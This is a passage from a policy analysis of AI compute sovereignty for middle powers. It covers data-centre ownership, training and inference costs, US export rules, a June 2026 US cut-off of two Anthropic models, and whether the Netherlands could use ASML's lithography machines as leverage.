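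Local ownership varies a lot. In South Korea's programme, the government and South Korean companies will own the chips. Canada's government promised the Canadian model developer Cohere up to C$240 million to buy computing capacity, but the American company CoreWeave runs the data centre. American companies also sell "sovereign" packages. According to CIO Dive's report on the Stanford study, OpenAI's package may widen local access to frontier models but gives the customer no further control over the underlying systems.

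Export conditions also vary. Britain, Canada, South Korea, India and most EU countries can generally buy Nvidia's best chips without an American licence, but the UAE needs one. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the Emirati firm G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

### Leicht's thresholds

Leicht, in *Datacenter Delusions*, asks what a country can do with its chips once it has them. Writing in 2025, he set out four domestic goals:

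- **Specialised inference:** running the models that are too sensitive, too important or too dependent on quick responses to run abroad, such as those that manage a power grid.
- **Inference sovereignty:** running all the models the country uses.
- **Narrow training:** training specialised models on confidential data, for example for the armed forces or manufacturers.
- **Frontier training:** training models that compete with the best in the world.

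Each goal needs different chips and buildings. Sensitive uses require data centres that can resist spies and saboteurs, while a country that mainly wants to run ordinary models can use older chips. Leicht therefore considered it risky to buy chips first and choose a purpose later. He thought most middle powers were heading for a "No Man's Land", with too few chips for the ambitious goals and no plan for the modest ones.

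A country could also export compute as oil states export oil. Leicht calls such a country an "AI oil power". It could earn rent, restrict world supply, help countries that suddenly need compute or, in an extreme crisis, switch sides between the United States and China. As a rough benchmark, he uses the 5% of world oil production that a major oil power controlled in the 2010s. In his best case, the UAE would have about 2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, which might be 5–10% of world compute.

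The UAE does not look on course to control enough compute to move the world market, though it may become a profitable host and a useful partner. Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts are less than 1% of the roughly 30 gigawatts that Europe 2031 estimates the world had at the start of 2026. Even the full 5 gigawatts would be only 1.4% of the 370 gigawatts Europe 2031 projects for 2031. American companies would also use most of the chips, and the UAE could not withhold those without breaking its agreements and risking its future supply.

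South Korea does better because its goals are modest. A Blackwell chip has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s, so South Korea's 260,000 Blackwell chips would provide 650,000 H100-equivalents, about what Broadcom shipped every month in the summer of 2026. That is too few to influence the market, but enough for specialised inference and narrow training. Samsung and Hyundai want the chips for their factories, cars and robots, and the government wants its share for Korean models.

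The EU's gigafactories fit Leicht's criticism better. Five sites with 100,000 Blackwell-class chips each would have the computing power of 1.25 million H100s. If the world's total computing power for AI merely doubled every year, the sites would have about 1.6% of it by May 2028, close to Leicht's estimate of 2%. They could still be useful to European developers, but the EU has not yet decided how much capacity should go to training large models and how much to running them.

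### The cost of running and training models

Running models takes the least expertise. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters. A model with a trillion parameters fits in a single server with eight modern accelerators. The number of servers a country needs depends on how much people use the model.

In 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that each of its eight-chip servers produced about 14,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, or 160 million a day per chip. If 20 million people, about as many as work in Canada, each used 100,000 tokens a day and the chips were busy 30% of the time, the country would need about 42,000 H100-class chips. The Commission estimates that a gigafactory costs €3–5 billion, or €30,000–50,000 for each newer chip, so this much capacity would cost roughly €500–800 million. If AI agents used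 10 million tokens a day for each worker, the cost would be a hundred times higher.

This range supports Leicht's view that what inference sovereignty requires keeps changing. He adds that a country would notice a disruption immediately because it can't store AI output the way it can store oil or gas for the winter. Almost any middle power can afford to run its most sensitive services at home, but running everything there may be unaffordable. Having chips also doesn't give a country the right to use the best models. Leicht thinks open models are usually a generation behind the frontier. The developers of closed models decide who may run them and where.

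The cost of training rises much more steeply. The estimates below assume that an H100 delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, and costs $2 an hour to rent.

| Model | Operations | Chips and time | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small specialised model | 10²³ | 1,000 H100s for three days | $140,000 |
| Good general model behind the frontier | 10²⁵ | 10,000 H100s for a month | $14 million |
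| Grok 4, near the frontier in mid-2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 Blackwells for two months | $700 million |
| Frontier model in late 2026 | About 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 100,000 Blackwells for 13 months | $5 billion |

The last row is a projection that assumes training compute has kept doubling about every six months, the historical rate that Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu cite. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) gives a somewhat higher cost for the smallest model, hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. All the figures leave out staff, data, failed runs and experiments, which can cost several times as much as the final run.

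A middle power could train a useful model behind the frontier. Jupiter could do the 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days if nobody else used it. A state could fall back on such a model if it lost access to foreign ones. But because the model wouldn't compete with American ones, it would give American developers no reason to change how they test or release their own.

### Pooling compute to build a frontier model

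Any middle power would find it very hard to pay for frontier AI alone, so some people propose building it together. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* makes the case that training a model is a large fixed cost, like writing a book, while running it is like printing copies. Countries could share the cost of training a model and then each run it at home, keeping control of their own data and sensitive uses.

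Together, all five gigafactories would have enough chips to complete the frontier training run projected for late 2026 in about 12 weeks. But if they were ready only in mid-2028, and training compute kept doubling every six months, a frontier run would by then be eight times larger and take them about 21 months. Linking distant sites would also slow the training. French and British research centres are working on ways to train a model across several countries without moving the data, but nobody has trained a frontier model this way.

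The pooled project would need far more chips than the final training run requires, because its researchers would run experiments and its members would want to use the model. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, says chip production is limiting new AI capacity in 2026, and argues that the shortage gives Washington more leverage over who gets chips. The project would therefore need American suppliers, and probably the American government, to help create a rival to American companies.

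According to the OECD post, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure overstates the talent available to middle powers, since it includes people such as a Canadian or French researcher who has worked in California for years. Some of these researchers might move for a public project with a good purpose and enough compute, but the project would still have to offer competitive pay and let them work as quickly as they could at a company.

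Governing a pooled AI developer may be harder than finding chips or people for it. The post suggests a few core sites, shared costs and quick decisions, and cites CERN, Airbus and the fusion project ITER as precedents. CERN is the best example of countries sharing one expensive facility, but it has no commercial rival that releases a better product every few months. Airbus took more than 30 years to deliver more aircraft than Boeing, its American competitor. ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006 and now expect its main research to begin in 2034. A pooled developer would also need one body with authority to delay or refuse a release, even when some members wanted the model immediately.

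Leicht thinks such a project would fail. He argues that today's frontier depends on what companies decided to build years ago, so a government that matches last year's American capacity is still falling behind. He doubts that a new method could make up the difference, because looking for one also takes a lot of compute and the leading companies have found several themselves. He worries most that the project would fail slowly. Ministers who had spent hundreds of millions would keep waiting for results and, to protect the investment, might push companies and public services to use a worse domestic model.

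The project's supporters reasonably note that DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral have come close to leading models while spending less. A pooled developer also wouldn't need to match the whole American industry, because the frontier developers don't yet use most of the world's compute. But Epoch AI expects that their share may become much larger within a few years, and world spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Pooling could well produce a good model somewhat behind the frontier, which members could use as a shared fallback. The post says the EU has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, but reaching the frontier would take a much larger and faster commitment.

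### What a host can demand

A state has legal authority over buildings and machines on its territory, whoever owns them. It can refuse planning permission or an electricity connection, send inspectors, and get a court order for records. It could also require data-centre operators to identify their large customers and report large training runs. In principle, it could make an outside safety test a condition of training a frontier model there.

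A host's leverage is limited because developers can train elsewhere. The World Bank describes compute as highly tradable across borders and estimates that the United States provides 87% of the world's cloud exports. A host with plenty of electricity and quick permits has more to bargain with, because many developers struggle to find sites. It gains more leverage once a company has spent billions on a building it can't move. But chips need replacing every few years, and a host that changes the terms may not get the next generation of chips.

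Hosting also doesn't give a state authority over decisions a company makes at its headquarters. If France ordered a developer to stop running a model in a French data centre, the developer could obey and keep running copies in Texas. To influence the model's release, France would have to rely on the developer wanting to sell in Europe, and that doesn't depend on where the chips are.

The host's law can also conflict with that of the operator's home country. Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU where this would break European law. But in June 2025 Microsoft's legal director in France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee the company would never have to give data to the American government.

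Richardson and colleagues point out that Washington's authority over American operators also lets it regulate chips already installed abroad, whereas traditional export controls apply when a chip changes hands. In November 2026 Washington found a way to extend its authority to many data centres without an American operator.

### The American rule on remote access

For years a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in another country. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to a 2009 US advisory opinion that said export controls did not cover providing computing power over a network. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) largely closed the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule aimed to stop companies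 from using data centres "in third countries" to get around existing restrictions.

The rule requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips knowing that they will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to certain companies. These companies, or their parent companies, are headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant compute as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

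Suppose a Malaysian company owns 5,000 H100s and rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. It is over the limit, and it can't avoid the rule by dividing the work between two linked sites, because the rule counts them together. The rule also covers later changes of use, so it applies even if the chips arrived before the Chinese customer did. The company has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". It could keep running its existing chips without a licence, but it might then be unable to buy more.

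*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that data centres must also check who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Washington therefore still decides which foreign customers a data centre may serve, even if the host country has full legal authority over the building and a local company owns everything in it. The rule is about China, not safety testing, but the US government could attach other conditions to chips in the same way.

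The rule also makes local ownership harder in some countries. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that someone will divert them. The concern has some basis, since Epoch AI had found trade data consistent with about $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia. But the requirement has an exception for buyers with American headquarters. A Brazilian cloud company now needs a licence to install Nvidia's best chips in São Paulo, while a qualifying American competitor does not, as long as the exporter reports the transaction.

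## What did the American cut-off of June 2026 show?

The November rule controls who may use American chips abroad. Five months earlier, the Commerce Department applied export controls to finished models, and allied governments learned that they could do little about it.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Anthropic's models to find and fix security flaws. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.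 Officials feared that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing members |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Approved American organisations |
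| 1 July | The general public | Approved American organisations, with foreign members still waiting |

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic reopen Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that these were over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

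### A private letter to one company

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department has often sent such letters to American companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This one became public only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

No one had used such a letter on a model before. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds that the letter cited. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet the letter applied to all foreigners. The letter also contradicted the 2009 advisory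 opinion, and two later ones, that had left remote access outside export controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that users who prompt Fable 5 never receive its weights or code.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority for the order plausible. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada disagreed and sued on 23 June, but Lutnick lifted the order a week later. Even a weak legal basis is enough for a short cut-off, because a company will usually comply at once and argue afterwards.

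The American government set the safety norm in this case. Anthropic accepted in its own policy that some users would get round some safeguards, and relied on several layers of protection and on monitoring to limit the harm. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test those safeguards before the launch. The Commerce Department then applied a stricter standard, which it did not publish. Anthropic objected that the same standard would stop every frontier developer from releasing new models. There is no public sign that Britain, despite helping with the tests, had any part in the decision.

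### What Europe had to lose

Press reports disagree about which European bodies were using Mythos before the order. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received access at the start of June. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA and NATO among the bodies that lost access, but also reports that Anthropic was still in talks with ENISA days before the order.

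In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, without naming them, and required each to meet its security conditions before getting access. ENISA therefore had an invitation but probably not yet access. On 1 July the European Commission confirmed that the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). NATO had confirmed that it would join, but that doesn't show it had started. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, when Anthropic had already released its successor, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

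European companies and public services lost Fable 5 after only three days. British hospitals and banks had reportedly built it into their work, but they can't have depended on it for long. Most users could go back to Opus 4.8, the Anthropic model they had probably been using the week before. A similar order against a model that had been on the market for a year would do far more damage.

### What London and Brussels tried

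The British government spent the first weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that an anonymous source close to President Trump had told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, and Britain did not get one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials had also indicated that any relaxation was more likely to apply worldwide than to Britain alone, which proved correct for Fable 5.

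The European Commission's spokesman first said publicly that measures like the cut-off "should not be discriminatory against partners", in Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, a Commission vice-president, then raised the matter with the Trump administration. At the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, President Macron led talks on giving allies access through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The trusted partners that Washington approved nine days later were all American. The press reports describe European requests but no threats, such as a threat to withhold ASML's chipmaking machines.

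### What ended the order

The public record points to a deal between Anthropic and Washington. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were very strong. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to powerful new models, prompt reports of serious misuse, and staff and compute for joint research.

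*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter lifting the order mentions three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. None of these commitments gives allied governments access, information or a vote. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for the severity of safeguard failures, and names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as partners.

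Allied pressure may still have helped in private. Trump met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at the G7 summit, and The Next Web reports that the meeting seemed to soften Trump's view of the company. But *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that American officials had told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it dealt with their security concerns. The government also faced plenty of pressure at home, including an open letter against the order signed by more than 80 security specialists at companies such as Nvidia and Adobe.

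Allies were lucky that Anthropic couldn't tell American customers from foreign ones. The shutdown hit American customers as hard as European ones, so Europe shared its problem with some of the most influential companies in the United States. If a developer could check nationality reliably, it could obey a similar order and keep serving Americans, and allies would have far less help in Washington.

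The American order of June 2026 showed that Washington could shut its allies out without consulting them, even when it did not mean to coerce them. Washington asked them for nothing, so it was not trying to use leverage over them. This supports Christakis, who argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate move against Europe, though some European politicians called it a "kill switch".

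### Would more data centres have helped?

Politicians across Europe called for more sovereignty in response. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that several wanted faster support for Mistral, while the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky proposed pooling compute with countries such as Canada and Australia. The two proposals would have had quite different effects in June.

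The order applied to Anthropic wherever Fable 5 ran, so more data centres would not have kept the model running. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that customers who used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else.

Europe could have used extra data centres to run open-weight models, which no developer can switch off once someone has downloaded them. The Chinese company Moonshot released a strong one, Kimi K3, in July, and recommends at least 64 accelerators to run it. That much capacity would cost about €2–3 million, based on the European Commission's cost estimate for a gigafactory, and Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has enough chips for 375 groups of 64. Europe therefore already had enough compute for a small emergency service. It would have gained more from storing a good model, testing it and practising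 the move to it than from building another large data centre.

The substitute would have been weaker at some of the work Europe most wanted Mythos for. The British and American testing institutes tried Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. That gap would matter to defenders trying to find their own weaknesses before an attacker does, though it may matter little to an office that mainly drafts documents.

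### Would home-made chips have helped?

European chips would have made almost no difference. Washington cut off two models but did not restrict the supply of accelerators, and a domestic factory is insurance against losing that supply.

Chips could matter more if the United States claimed authority over models that other countries train. It briefly did so in January 2025, in a rule that the Trump administration rescinded before its main obligations took effect. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, says the rule covered the weights of certain advanced closed models trained abroad on chips made with American technology or equipment. The rule included an exception for companies from certain allied countries, but Washington could omit it from a future rule. Such a rule would still apply to models trained on European accelerators if the factory that made the chips relied on American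 machines.

### Would a European model have helped?

A European model as good as Fable 5 would have softened the loss most. Customers could have moved to it within days if it ran on servers outside American control. Mistral's models were not as good as Fable 5 in June.

Such a model might also have affected the American decision, though probably not much. A ban is less useful for security if foreigners can get the same abilities elsewhere, and it costs more if customers leave for a European rival. But Anthropic had told the government on the first day that other public models could find the same flaws, and later confirmed this for several, including an earlier version of Kimi that anyone could download. Washington still kept the order in place for 18 days. It might also have pressed the EU to restrict a European rival.

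If the European model had had a similar weakness, European authorities would have had to decide whether it should stay on the market, and other governments might have copied their decision. Data centres and chips don't give a government that authority unless a frontier developer comes with them.

### What smaller states can attain

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, used the June order as the main example in their August 2026 paper. They think a state without a frontier developer can realistically buy some kinds of control, but not frontier training. The costs below are their rough estimates.

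| Kind of control | Cost | Use in another cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Running open or licensed models at home for government and vital services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Keeps the most sensitive services going |
| Legal control over data, and power to audit models in use | Modest | Limits what foreign companies can see |
| Adapting open models to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Makes the substitute more useful |
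| Testing models and training skilled staff | Tens of millions a year | Lets a government judge the danger for itself |
| Training frontier models | Over $1 billion for one large run by 2027 | Could replace the lost model |

The last row is out of reach mainly because a state would have to keep paying for frontier training runs, whose cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. But better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, so a fallback model behind the frontier keeps getting cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski call such a model "a floor, not parity". It would cover much routine security work, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code, but attackers might have better models than the defenders.

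Open-weight models are an uncertain fallback. In July the US government was reportedly considering limits on Chinese ones, and China could stop its companies from publishing new ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to keep their own copies of these models.

They acknowledge that they are generalising from one case and that the June cut-off may have been an exception. Later evidence favours their view that governments tend to reuse a tool once it has worked. Also in June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at Washington's request, without a formal order. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) places both cases in a wider shift towards ad hoc government control.

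Britain has most of what Woodward and Rogoyski consider attainable, including a public supercomputer and a respected testing institute, but it still lost access like everyone else. They conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is "chiefly diplomatic", and advise allies to seek published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions and remedies. Most of this would protect access, but advance consultation would also let allies comment on a safety decision before Washington made it. Britain couldn't get even an exemption by asking in June, so allies would probably need to offer something Washington wants or be able to withhold something it needs.

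## Can Europe use its hold on chipmaking machines as a threat?

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the EUV machines that print the most advanced chips, including the processors in AI accelerators. This makes the Netherlands the middle power best placed to withhold something American AI developers need, and it wouldn't have to build a foundry or a data centre first. Whether it could use an embargo threat to gain a say over AI safety depends on how fast an embargo would work, who would lose most from it, and how Washington would respond.

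### How an embargo would reach AI developers

ASML sells to chipmakers, not to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Its largest customer is TSMC, and its other EUV customers include Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel. To pressure developers in California, the Netherlands would have to stop ASML from supplying factories that are mostly in Taiwan and South Korea.

A ban on new EUV machines would slow the growth of chip production without reducing it at first, because chip factories already have many of them. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that ASML had built 340 by July 2026 and that 26 had been decommissioned, which leaves 314. ASML has recently sold about 50 a year.

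AI also needs fewer of these machines than one might expect. The leading-edge factory in the earlier estimate for Japan would process 25,000 wafers a month, enough for 4.8 million accelerators a year. By rough industry figures, an advanced wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, and each machine manages about 50,000 exposures a month:

25,000 wafers × 20 exposures ÷ 50,000 = 10 machines

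The memory chips would need some more machines, but ten is only about 3% of those in use. If machines were scarce, chipmakers would probably favour AI customers over phone and laptop makers, because AI customers can pay more. Frontier developers would then be among the last to face shortages, but their demand is growing so fast that the existing machines would not meet it for long.

Withholding parts or servicing would work faster. ASML monitors its EUV machines online, only ASML can move them, and its engineers handle the components in customers' factories. Such support can end quickly, as it did when American toolmakers withdrew from the Chinese memory maker YMTC in 2022. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could disable TSMC's machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan.

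| What the Netherlands stops | Effect on chip factories | Effect on AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| New machines | Expansion slows after six months to a year | Chip supply grows more slowly after a year or more |
| Spare parts | Output falls over weeks or months, as stocks run out | Fewer new chips after six to nine months |
| Servicing and software | Machines become slower and less accurate over weeks or months | Fewer new chips after six to nine months |
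| All use, through a remote shutdown | Advanced production stops at once | New chips run out after about five months |

These are estimates, because no government has ever cut off a factory that uses EUV machines. They assume that an advanced chip takes three or four months to make and another month or two to package, test and install.

Even the remote shutdown would leave every existing data centre running, so a developer could finish training its current model and release it before chips ran short. An embargo would be a poor way to stop a particular release, but it could threaten a developer's plans for the following years. It would also reduce the supply for every other buyer of advanced chips, including European ones.

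The Dutch government could try to make the threat more targeted by attaching conditions to its export licences. It could, for example, let TSMC buy new machines only if TSMC refused to make chips for developers that reject outside safety tests. TSMC would then have to choose between its only supplier of EUV machines and its largest customers, which are American, and it would certainly ask Washington for help.

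### Who decides

EU law leaves export licences to national governments, so the Dutch government decides whether ASML can export its machines. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, argues that people who call ASML a European bargaining chip overlook this, and that the US prefers to deal with one European government at a time. A single government can act faster than 27, but the Netherlands would also face American pressure as a country of 18 million people, with no guarantee that its neighbours would share the consequences.

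Brussels has one way to act, the Anti-Coercion Instrument. In force since December 2023, it lets the EU answer economic pressure with trade measures, including export limits, if enough member states agree. After Washington tightened its controls on ASML, van der Lugt (2024) wanted the EU to consider using it in *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*. She argues that the Netherlands had made its security decision, so when the United States overruled it, the issue became a trade dispute, which is the EU's responsibility.

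That argument works for ASML's sales but would be hard to extend to AI safety, because a developer that refuses an outside test isn't coercing anyone. The instrument is more useful for defending a safety rule Europe already has than for demanding a new one. It would fit much better if, for example, Washington threatened tariffs to make the EU drop its AI rules.

### What The Hague has done so far

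The Dutch government has restricted ASML's exports several times, always to China and, according to Casteels, always under American pressure. In 2018 it approved a licence to send EUV technology to China. American defence officials then met their Dutch counterparts at the Dutch embassy in Washington, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House. The Netherlands let the licence lapse in 2019, before ASML had shipped any EUV machines there.

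In 2023 the Netherlands extended its export controls to ASML's most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use the older kind of lithography that China's SMIC relies on. Van der Lugt writes that American officials even brought up their support for Ukraine in the talks. Four months later the United States claimed authority over some older DUV machines as well.

Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, are more hopeful. According to Casteels, they argue that Europe has leverage because Washington needed Dutch cooperation to keep these machines out of China. They call the general idea "sovereignty through indispensability". The phrase describes well why Washington spent years persuading the Dutch instead of ignoring them.

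But the Dutch got little in return. In van der Lugt's account, the clearest concession came in 2022, when Washington also restricted American etching machines after Dutch companies complained that their American competitors could still sell to China. This shared the burden more fairly but had nothing to do with how anyone develops AI. A government that has never refused an ally a machine would also have trouble convincing Washington that it was about to start. So p in the earlier test, the probability the target assigns to the threat being carried out, is very small.

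### Who would pay

ASML earned more than €32 billion in 2025, and its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says that less than 1% came from Europe. An embargo on the chipmakers that supply American AI developers would therefore cut off most of ASML's customers. Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, reports that the company's sales reached €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The Netherlands would lose tax revenue and possibly thousands of jobs, and ASML would have less money for the research that keeps it ahead.

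A European foundry would do little to change this. The factory in the earlier estimate would need about ten EUV machines, a fifth of the number ASML sells in a year, and most would be one-time purchases.

The United States could lose much more in total than the Netherlands, since the world is spending almost $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, so the threatened damage, D, is large. But the Netherlands would start losing money in the first week, while American developers would have months before they ran short of chips. Both sides would know this, so American officials could reasonably expect the Dutch to give in first.

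Whether the threat works also depends heavily on what the Netherlands asks for. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an embargo would cost the United States $500 billion. If the Dutch wanted early access to a new model for their security agencies, which might cost the United States the equivalent of $1 billion, the threat would work as long as the United States saw a more than 0.2% chance that refusing would lead to an embargo. If they wanted American developers to delay their best models by six months, at a cost of $100 billion, that chance would have to be above 20%. The Dutch might therefore be able to use the same machines to secure early access but not a safety rule.

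### How the Foreign Direct Product Rule works

The United States can retaliate through ASML itself. Its San Diego division builds the light source for every EUV machine, so ordinary American export controls apply to that part. The Foreign Direct Product Rule covers goods that companies make elsewhere. It has several versions, but they work in roughly the same way:

1. The rule starts with an item made outside the United States, such as a machine from a Dutch factory.
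2. It asks whether the maker used certain American technology or software, or a plant whose main equipment depends on them. Newer versions also cover an item that merely contains a chip made in this way.
3. It asks whether the seller knows that the item is going to a country, company or use that the rule names.
4. If the answer to both questions is yes, the seller needs an American licence, even if neither the seller nor the buyer is American. A seller that goes ahead without one risks heavy fines and the loss of its American suppliers.

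The US foreign direct product rule can restrict exports of foreign-made machines if they contain chips made with American equipment. Almost every modern machine contains chips, and almost every chip factory uses American equipment, so few machines fall outside this test. In December 2024 Washington issued a version of the rule for chipmaking machines but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own export controls.

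A separate American rule, the de minimis rule, depends on how much of a foreign product's value comes from American content. The usual threshold is 25%. In 2023 Washington overruled that year's Dutch decision by lowering the threshold to zero for some lithography machines.

Washington can use export rules such as the Foreign Direct Product Rule to block ASML's sales, but it couldn't use them to restart deliveries if the Netherlands stopped ASML from supplying TSMC. Cutting off ASML's supply of light sources would be an odd response too, since it would only worsen the shortage of EUV machines.

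American retaliation would more likely take other forms. Washington could stop the Netherlands from selling the machines to anyone else, or press ASML's large American workforce to keep servicing the ones in use. It could also raise tariffs, withhold military support, or cut off European access to frontier models, as it did briefly in June. According to The Economist, some European officials and executives already worry that the Trump administration wants to push ASML to move more of its business to America. An embargo would give Washington a much stronger reason to push for that move.

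### The MATCH Act

A bill in Congress would reduce Europe's hold further. Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. It aims to stop sales of DUV machines to Chinese chipmakers and to restrict spare parts, software and servicing for the hundreds of machines already in China. Allies would have 150 days to align their controls. If they did not, the bill would direct Washington to extend the Foreign Direct Product Rule to any machine with even one American component or piece of software, which Casteels says would cover nearly everything ASML builds.

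The bill is now close to passing. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed. Negotiators had replaced the original ban on servicing with a requirement that ASML get American permission to service restricted machines in China. Congress is expected to vote before its holiday break. If the 150 days began around the new year, they would end around the end of May 2027.

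ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. JPMorgan estimates a loss of 10% of ASML's expected revenue in 2028, according to 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026). Either loss would hurt, but ASML could survive it, especially while AI companies want more chips than factories can make.

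The Dutch government has objected loudly. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". Prime Minister Rob Jetten criticised the MATCH Act beside President Macron in Paris, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reports that he then announced a direct appeal to Congress. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also objected, and the White House told European officials that the bill was Congress's own initiative, as 葉 reports.

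None of them has publicly threatened to withhold a machine. If the Netherlands won't make that threat to protect its most valuable company, it is unlikely to make it over safety tests at an American developer. Dutch ministers also want ASML to be free to sell more machines, and an embargo would reduce its sales.

The MATCH Act also weakens Bruegel's argument. Washington values Dutch consent because it needs that consent to keep machines out of China. Once American law forbids the sales whether or not the Dutch government agrees, Washington needs that consent less. American officials would still want Dutch help to check shipments and prosecute smugglers.

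The EU could respond by extending its Blocking Statute, which forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions. ASML would then have to break either European or American law. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, most large European companies in that position obeyed the American sanctions.

### Pax Silica

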